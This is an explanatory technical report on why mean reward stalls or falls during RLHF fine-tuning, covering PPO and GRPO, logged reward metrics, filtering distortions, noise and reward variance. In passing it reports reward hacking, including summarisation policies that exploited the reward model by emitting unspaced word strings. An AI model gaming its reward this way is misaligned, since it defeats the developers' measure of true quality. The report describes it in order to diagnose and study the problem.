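# Reward collapse in RLHF: why mean reward stalls or falls during language-model fine-tuning, and how to find the cause

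## How reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a reward curve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by imitating example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model gives each one a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more frequent. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard around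 the launch of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

The last step often runs for thousands of batches. To track progress, practitioners plot the mean reward of each batch against the number of updates so far. This plot is the reward curve, and it should rise. In this report, reward collapse means that the mean reward falls, or stays flat far below what is attainable, for longer than sampling noise can explain. A curve that levels off near the best attainable reward is not a collapse, because training has finished.

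### The reward model

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic setup, which requires four models to run together. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of it, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training started. The reward model scores the responses, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a response.

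The reward model is normally a language model with a new output layer that produces one number for a whole response. Its training data consist of prompts $x$, each with a response $y_c$ that a person chose and a response $y_r$ that the same person rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, the probability of that choice depends on the gap between the two scores:

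$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two responses score the same, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would leave it unchanged. The vertical axis of a reward curve therefore has no natural zero when the rewards come from a learned reward model.

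### One prompt through one update

For example, given the prompt "Explain the tides to a ten-year-old", the policy samples four responses, token by token, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3.

The training code then charges each response for drift. It compares the probability of the text under the policy with the probability of the same text under the reference model, and subtracts a penalty where the policy has moved away. Over all prompts, the quantity to maximise is

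$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which the code has to estimate from samples. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The score is the raw output of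 the reward model, and the penalised reward is the score minus the penalty.

Whether a reward of 3 is good depends on what the policy usually gets on this prompt. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to get the advantage. If all four responses have drifted equally, the penalty does not change the gaps between their rewards. Using the group's average reward as the baseline then gives advantages of −1, 0, 0 and +1.

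The advantages enter the policy gradient, the direction in which the optimiser moves the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The action $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all tokens before it, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points towards weights that make the token more likely, so the update raises the token's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The formula uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ to turn the gradient of an average into an average over samples, so the optimiser does not have to differentiate through the reward model. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the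 baseline does not depend on the sampled token, because the extra term then averages to zero.

### PPO and GRPO

Sampling responses is expensive, so practitioners reuse each batch, commonly for one to four gradient steps by Lambert's account. After the first of these steps the policy is no longer quite the model that produced the samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, tracks the difference with the probability ratio

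$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the policy at the time of sampling. PPO maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta) A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the paper suggests $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier than it was at sampling, its contribution to the gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has dropped by more than 20%. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, however, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still works to reverse the change.

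Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot-control tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without a clip or any other restraint, it was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than the random one it started from. These were small networks trained for robot control, so the result supports the general claim that unrestrained updates are dangerous, but not a particular $\epsilon$ for language models.

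PPO takes its baseline from the critic, which gives each token its own advantage. That network is costly: the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its typical size at that of the policy itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. In the form that *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training models to search the web, gives, the advantage of response $i$ is

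$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For the four explanations of the tides, the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, regardless of the quality of its sentence. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a replacement for PPO's clip, adds a small constant to the denominator in case the rewards barely differ, and notes that the estimate's quality depends on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards.

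GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip but usually applies the drift penalty differently. PPO code commonly subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, whereas standard GRPO code adds it to the loss as a separate term. Two runs with the same written objective can therefore log different quantities as "reward".

### Rewards from a program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward in place of a learned reward model, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running unit tests on code. Sampling, advantage calculation and updates work the same way. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on failing runs comes from this kind of training, and it is relevant to RLHF when the fault is in the parts that the two methods share.

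A learned score varies continuously and stands in for human judgement, so its errors can grow as the policy moves away from the text in the comparison data. A verifiable reward is often just 1 or 0. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) analyses this case for GRPO. If a fraction $q$ of the group is correct, the formula above gives each correct response an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With one correct answer among eight, that answer gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. A checker cannot drift as a learned score can, although it can have gaps. Lambert adds that many reasoning projects switch off the KL penalty, so their results carry over less directly to RLHF runs that keep it.

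### Why the curve should rise

The expectation of a rising curve has a simple core. Suppose an update multiplied the probability of each response by $1 + \eta A(y)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus the current mean. The new mean reward would then be

$$\bar{r}_{\mathrm{new}} = \bar{r}_{\mathrm{old}} + \eta\, \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

Suppose the four explanations of the tides are the only possible responses, each with probability 0.25, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The update lowers the probability of the worst to 0.225 and raises that of the best to 0.275, so the mean reward rises from 2 to 2.05. This increase is $\eta$ times the variance of the reward. Because a variance cannot be negative, the mean can stay the same under this idealised update but cannot fall.

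In practice, the mean reward often falls from one step to the next. Each update changes weights that all prompts share and relies on only a few samples. It also maximises the penalised reward, so it may lower the raw score to reduce drift. Over many steps, the mean reward should still rise if a few conditions hold.

The rewards have to differ among responses the policy actually produces. The variance term in the formula measures this difference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when this variance is small, the reward climbs extremely slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

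The score also has to reflect the quality of the responses. Razin and colleagues describe the reward model as a proxy for an unknown ground-truth reward, and developers hope that raising the proxy reward also raises the true one. If the proxy is poor, the curve can still rise, but the rise is not reliable evidence that the responses are improving. The policy may gain score through features that do not make the responses better, which is called reward hacking.

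The third condition is that the samples come from the current policy, because the policy gradient is an average over that policy's responses. PPO's ratio corrects for a small lag between sampling and updating, but only if the probabilities of the sampled tokens are right, and the correction becomes unreliable once the policy has moved far from the one that generated the samples. Large steps cause a related problem, because the gradient describes the objective only near the current weights.

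### Three shapes of failure

Some curves are flat from the start. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters or fewer on mathematics, with separate rewards for a correct answer, a whole-number answer and the right formatting tags. The correctness reward climbed steadily under the paper's own reward schemes but not under two others in the comparison. The paper's explanation is that the small models learned easier patterns in the reward instead. The comparison used a single random seed, so it is more useful as an example of a flat curve than as a ranking of the schemes.

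Other curves peak and then decline. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) used GRPO to make a reasoning model more concise, with a bonus for short correct answers and, in some runs, a length penalty on wrong ones. Every run with the penalty eventually collapsed, even at the smallest of its three weights, 0.01. One run without the penalty, started from a different initialisation, also collapsed midway through training, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. The paper defines "reward collapse" numerically as average reasoning length falling below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark, and accuracy staying at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps. This definition uses accuracy and length, not mean reward, so a run could meet it while the logged reward looked healthy.

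Mean reward can also drop suddenly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a run that trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Within the first 60 steps, accuracy on the training questions and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero, while the loss and the gradient spiked. A rerun did not collapse even though it used the same model and data seeds, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that a setup is safe.

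All three examples use verifiable rewards. The shape of a reward curve also does not identify its cause. A curve can be flat because the rewards barely differ, or because a penalty is so strong that the policy can hardly change.

### An older meaning of the term

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song et al., 2023) uses the term "reward collapse" for a different problem from a stalled or falling reward curve. This problem arises while training the reward model, before reinforcement learning begins. When people rank several responses to each prompt and the reward model fits those rankings very closely, it assigns the same distribution of rewards to every prompt. The distribution should instead depend on the prompt. Responses to a request for a story can vary in quality by many degrees, whereas responses to a question with one correct answer should score either high or low.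 Song and colleagues attribute the problem to a ranking objective that ignores the prompt, and they propose varying the objective by prompt. A reward model can collapse in this sense while the policy's reward curve rises normally.

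## What the plotted mean reward measures

A reward curve can fall without the policy getting worse, because the plotted number may include a penalty, leave out some of the responses, or come from a scale that changed during the run. Before looking for the cause of a collapse, it helps to check which quantity the training code averaged, and over which responses.

### Score, penalty and penalised reward

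TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, logs the score and the drift penalty separately when it runs PPO. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation page for this part of the library, defines four quantities that matter here:

| Name in the log | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `objective/scores` | mean score from the reward model or checker |
| `objective/kl` | mean KL divergence between the policy and the reference model |
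| `objective/non_score_reward` | the drift penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence summed over the response's tokens |
| `objective/rlhf_reward` | the penalised reward, which is the score minus the penalty |

Descriptions of the penalty's sign differ. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, describes the penalty as a negative number that the code adds to the score. Subtracting a positive penalty gives the same total, but anyone who recomputes the total from the log should check the sign first.

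The default $\beta$ in TRL is 0.05. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used the same value when they reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. Suppose that during such a run the mean score rises from 0 to 2.0 while the KL divergence of whole responses rises from 0 to 50 nats. The penalised reward starts at 0 and ends at

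$$2.0 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.5$$

For the same responses, the curve of scores rises while the curve of penalised rewards falls. The fall shows a problem with the optimisation, because PPO is supposed to increase the penalised reward, which was higher before training. It does not show that the responses are worse, since a good response can be very different from what the reference model would write.

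Response length affects the penalty too, because the divergence adds up over tokens. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, the penalty is 0.5 for a 100-token response and 2.5 for a 500-token response. The coefficient $\beta$ may also change during training. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a report on an early version of TRL, describes code that adjusts it to reach a target divergence. If the score is 2.0 and the divergence is 20 nats, doubling $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the penalised reward from 1.0 to 0, even though the responses are the same.

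Even the logged score may contain a deduction. TRL has an option that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, usually because it reached the length limit. If the deduction is 1.0 and the share of such responses grows from 5% to 25%, the mean score drops by 0.2.

GRPO logs differ from PPO logs. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, `reward` is a weighted sum of the reward functions. It excludes the drift penalty, so the penalty cannot lower this curve directly. When $\beta$ is zero, which is the default, TRL logs no KL divergence. Metric names can also be misleading across libraries. NVIDIA's documentation for its training library defines `kl_penalty` as the divergence before multiplication by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, mistaking it for the penalty would overstate the penalty twentyfold.

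### Discarding groups with equal rewards

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If the training code computes the mean reward after this filter, the curve no longer shows the policy's success rate.

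The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every prompt is equally difficult, so that each response is correct with the same probability $p$, and that correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The policy samples $G$ independent responses per prompt. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the filter keeps a share $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$ of the groups. Before filtering, the mean reward is $p$. The all-correct groups supply $p^G$ of that mean and the all-wrong groups supply nothing, which leaves $p - p^G$ for the groups that remain. Their mean reward is therefore

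$$\bar{r}_{\mathrm{kept}} = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

With eight responses per group, this gives:

| True success rate | Share of groups kept | Plotted mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98% | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.87 |

A group that survives the filter has at most seven correct answers out of eight, so the plotted mean can never exceed 0.875. A policy that has almost solved its training set therefore appears to have stalled well before doing so. The plotted mean also cannot fall below 0.125, and a tenfold improvement in the unfiltered mean, from 0.01 to 0.10, appears as a rise from 0.13 to 0.18. These limits depend on the group size and the reward values. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which happens to give the same ceiling of 0.875.

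Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes the distortion worse. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes a different way of allocating samples, describes how the filter removes very hard and very easy prompts and leaves a narrow band of medium difficulty. As a result, the plotted mean can fall while the policy improves. Suppose the success rate stays at 0.5 on half of the prompts and rises from 0.90 to 0.99 on the other half. The true mean rises from 0.70 to 0.745. But the filter now discards most groups from the easier half, so the harder prompts dominate the plotted mean, which falls from 0.62 to 0.53.

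Filtering can still help training. When Yu and colleagues added it to GRPO as the last of several changes, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. The remedy for the misleading plot is to show the mean over all sampled responses, before filtering, next to the filtered mean. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* calls the filtered mean `filtered_reward`, which makes the two harder to confuse. It also helps to count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, because TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std`, the share of samples in groups with equal rewards, rises both when the policy masters its prompts and when it fails them completely.

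### Changes of scale, prompts and sampling settings

Some training code normalises the rewards in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The normalised rewards average zero at every step, so a plot of their mean stays flat whatever the policy does. Huang and colleagues describe a variant that adds the mean back after the division, which keeps the mean curve informative, although the standard deviation is always one. GRPO's advantages also average zero within each group, so the mean advantage doesn't measure progress.

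A constant offset does not cause this problem. Huang and colleagues shifted their reward model once, before reinforcement learning, so that the human-written reference summaries had a mean score of zero. A mean score above zero then shows that the policy's summaries score higher, on average, than the reference summaries.

If the reward model changes during a run, mean rewards from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, with four random seeds each, and scored the same validation data with all of them. The mean score was 4.8 for the 6.9-billion-parameter models and 0.9 for the 2.8-billion-parameter models, so replacing one with the other could move the curve by almost four points with no change in the policy. Replacing a model with another of the same size could also move the curve, because the mean score of the 2.8-billion-parameter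 models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of scores also differed by model size, so subtracting a constant would not make the old and new curves fully comparable. It is safer to start a new curve and score one fixed set of responses with both reward models.

Mean reward also depends on the mix of prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could score every story two points higher than every answer to a coding question without increasing its loss. If the share of story prompts then rises from 30% to 60%, the mean score rises by 0.6. With verifiable rewards, such shifts usually come from changes in difficulty. A dataset sorted from easy to hard produces a falling curve even if the policy improves on every problem. Huang and colleagues shuffled their 116,722 prompts before each pass through the data, which prevents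 a lasting trend of this kind. If the mix has to change, developers can plot a separate curve for each type of prompt or regularly evaluate the policy on a fixed set of prompts.

Training and validation curves can also differ because the code uses different sampling settings for each. A lower temperature makes sampling favour likely tokens more strongly. Suppose a response depends on one choice between a good token with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 1.0, the policy succeeds 70% of the time. At 0.7, TRL's default for PPO, the same weights succeed 77% of the time. Yu and colleagues validated with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. A gap between the two curves may therefore come from these settings rather than from what the policy has learned.

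Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often correlated little with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on the training set. One can test this explanation in another run by sampling responses to some of the training prompts with the validation settings. If the gap between training and validation remains, the sampling settings did not cause it.

### Sampling noise

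Each point on the curve is an average over a limited number of responses, so it moves even when the policy stays the same. If the scores have standard deviation $s$ and the batch holds $n$ independent responses, the standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The largest reward models of Huang and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.9 on the validation data, and their PPO batches held 512 responses. This gives

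$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1.9}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.08$$

The validation data came from many policies, so the spread within one policy's batch may be smaller or larger. The standard deviation for a real run should come from that run's log.

The difference between two batches' mean rewards has a standard error of about 0.12, so a drop of 0.1 from one batch to the next is unremarkable. Isolated larger drops are also expected. Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses, or about 1,950 batches, and chance alone would put the means of roughly 90 of those batches more than two standard errors from their expected value. Averaging over several batches makes a lasting decline easier to detect. If the policy hardly changes over 20 batches, their mean has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall of 0.1 between two such averages is probably real.

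These figures assume independent responses, which GRPO does not produce. The scores within a group tend to be similar because the responses share a difficulty and a topic. Eight responses to one prompt therefore say less about the policy's average over all prompts than eight responses to different prompts. If $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts, the standard error becomes

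$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{1 + (G-1)\rho}$$

If 512 responses are divided equally among 64 prompts and half of the variance is between prompts, the standard error is 0.18, compared with 0.08 if all the responses were independent. The `reward_std` in Hugging Face's GRPO log covers the whole batch, so dividing it by the square root of the number of responses understates the standard error. A better estimate is the standard deviation of the prompts' mean rewards, divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

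### Score and true quality

Even if the plot includes the score of every response on a fixed scale, and the trend is too large to be noise, mean reward measures only what the reward model or checker rewards. True quality, as people or an independent judge would rate it, can rise or fall whether mean reward rises or falls, which gives four combinations.

The penalised reward and the score can both rise, as developers intend. PPO raised both in Huang and colleagues' runs. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references nearly 80% of the time.

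The score can also rise while quality falls. In two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter policy, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats. Both runs achieved a higher penalised reward, even after penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25 were subtracted. But the judge preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, and the policy had begun to write long strings of words without spaces. Hugging Face tested a supervised model of the same size from the same project and found a preference rate of 33.0%, so training had probably made these two policies worse than their starting point. The comparison is approximate because one evaluation used GPT-3.5 as the judge and the other used GPT-4o mini. Hugging Face's own PPO run from that supervised model reached 64.7%, so a policy of this size can avoid the failure. Hugging Face advises that the penalised reward should keep going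 up if training works, but the two failed runs would have passed that test.

Both can fall, as they did in the sudden collapse of the Gemma 4 E2B run described earlier. With an answer checker, a fall in accuracy on unchanged questions usually means that the policy has lost ability, unless it still solves the problems but writes its answers in a form the checker cannot parse.

Finally, the score can fall while quality improves, for example when a developer repairs a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model. Suppose someone raised $\beta$ in one of the two failed summarisation runs until the policy put spaces between its words again. The summaries would become usable, but the score would probably fall because the unreadable text had scored highly. A rule that stopped training whenever the score declined would end this run before the policy had fully recovered.

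## Flat curves caused by too little difference between rewards

A policy learns from a prompt when training makes its higher-reward responses more likely relative to its lower-reward ones. If all the responses it samples get about the same reward, training has no basis for favoring any of them, and the mean reward on that prompt doesn't change. When this happens on most of the training prompts, the whole reward curve is flat, even if the rest of the training code works correctly.

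Suppose a policy can give only two responses to a prompt, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. It picks the good one with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the gap between the two logits, the raw numbers that the network produces before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The expected reward is simply $p$, and its gradient with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

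At $p = 0.5$ the gradient is 0.25. At $p = 0.01$ it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, although this policy has more reward to gain. In this example the gradient, $p(1-p)$, is also the variance of the reward.

Supervised training on the good response avoids this weakness because it maximises $\log p$, whose gradient with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, or 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. If $z$ follows the gradient in very small steps, the time it needs to reach $p = 0.5$ is the integral of one over the gradient. Starting from $p = 0.01$, this is 108 units of time for reinforcement learning and 5.6 for supervised training. Starting from $p = 0.001$, it is 1,013 and 7.9. Making the good response ten times rarer therefore multiplies the reinforcement-learning time by about nine and the supervised time by only 1.4.

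### From two responses to a language model

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the same effect limits any model that chooses its tokens through a softmax. For a prompt $x$ and rewards between −1 and 1, their Theorem 1 states that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

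$V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the logits are to changes in the weights. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's possible responses to the prompt. If STD falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The mean reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient is as small when every response is equally mediocre as when every response is excellent.

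The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so a large standard deviation doesn't guarantee a large gradient. The bound also grows with response length, so it doesn't provide a threshold to apply to a training log. A similar bound holds for PPO, with an extra term for the distance between the current policy and the one that produced the samples. That term is zero at the start of each PPO iteration and usually stays small.

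Razin and colleagues tested how often this matters on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained GPT-2 on two datasets and T5-base on the other five, once with PPO and once with supervised training on the reference answers. For most datasets, the reward was an automatic measure of overlap with those answers. In three datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen), a noticeable share of the prompts had a low mean reward and almost no spread in reward. The table shows the mean training reward on these three, with IMDB for comparison.

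| Dataset | Before training | After PPO | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

NarrativeQA contains questions about passages of text. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs earned the same low reward, and PPO made no progress. On three of the four datasets without this problem, PPO reached a higher training reward than supervised training did.

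PPO might have failed in this comparison because it never sampled a good response, whereas supervised training is given the right answers. Razin and colleagues therefore built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient over all possible labels, without sampling. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels per example. They then rewarded a single label, which for 10% of the examples was not among those the network had learned. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. The result was the same when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward was not the cause.

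The two models are small by today's standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. The mechanism should still carry over to RLHF because the theorem does not depend on where the reward comes from. To find out how many prompts it affects in a modern run, developers have to measure it on their own policy.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Low variance can also come from the reward model. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gave the four explanations of the tides scores of 1.999, 2, 2 and 2.001 instead of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the ranking would be the same, but the variance would be a million times smaller.

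In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues derive the minimum time that training needs under such a reward model. For the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, policy gradient needs at least

$$t \ge C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the initial policy's rewards, averaged over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the response length and the sensitivity of the logits to the weights. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer, and the real time may be longer still. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the score. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are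 small too, which rules out a rapid escape. It assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward more slowly than an inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues prove this by constructing two extreme reward models for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, so training can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. The inaccurate model scores one excellent response far above the others and ranks the rest almost entirely wrongly. Training with it raises the true reward quickly, provided that the policy already gives the excellent response a reasonable probability. The proof shows that such reward models exist, but not how common they are.

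Their experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and a supervised Pythia-2.8B model as the policy. A published reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth from the ground truth by multiplying its rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking of responses to each prompt correct. They put all six on a common overall scale and then trained the policy with RLOO. This method is related to GRPO, but its baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and it does not divide by the rewards' standard deviation.

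The sixth model had an accuracy of 100% and a reward variance of 0.11. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, but they had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and raised the ground-truth reward faster. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of these five also raised the ground-truth reward more than training on the unaltered ground truth, whose variance was 0.26. That advantage did not last in longer runs, where the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

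Across the reward models, initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the increase in ground-truth reward. In three variants with a one-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with training reward ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, but the correlation with ground-truth reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance therefore looks like a good predictor of whether the training reward will rise but a weak predictor of whether the responses will improve, although each correlation is based on only a few reward models.

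Variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, because it measures how much scores differ across the responses the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models. The table shows the increase in ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs, for three policies of about one billion parameters.

| Policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
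|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, supervised | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.108 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, supervised | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.105 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for training the supervised Llama model, where it induced a reward variance of 0.60, and the worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same size, where the variance was 0.30. Some of the other gaps are within the noise, and in a second set of runs, with three policies of about three billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for all of them. These results are reason to distrust a universal ranking of reward models, but they do not show that every policy needs its own ranking.

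RM-Gemma-2B induced the highest reward variance and the largest increase in training reward for every policy in the table. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and it led to the smallest real improvement for two of the three policies. Someone choosing a reward model by variance alone would have picked it. Measuring both variance and accuracy in advance takes little compute compared with a training run. Razin and colleagues did so by sampling ten responses to each of 500 prompts.

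### Unanimous groups

With a checker that awards 1 or 0, all the answers in a group can earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. For $G$ independent responses with success rate $p$, the chance of such a unanimous group is the share that dynamic sampling would discard:

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
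| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |

At a success rate of 0.01, a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each contains about five groups that contribute to the policy gradient, although each of the other 59 takes as much compute to generate.

The average success rate can hide the problem. If a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, its mean reward is 0.5, but it learns nothing because all the responses in each group get the same reward. The standard deviation of rewards within groups, which Von Csefalvay calls the most important metric for GRPO, is zero for every group in this example. The standard deviation over the whole batch would look ideal, because it would be 0.5, the highest value that rewards of 1 and 0 allow.

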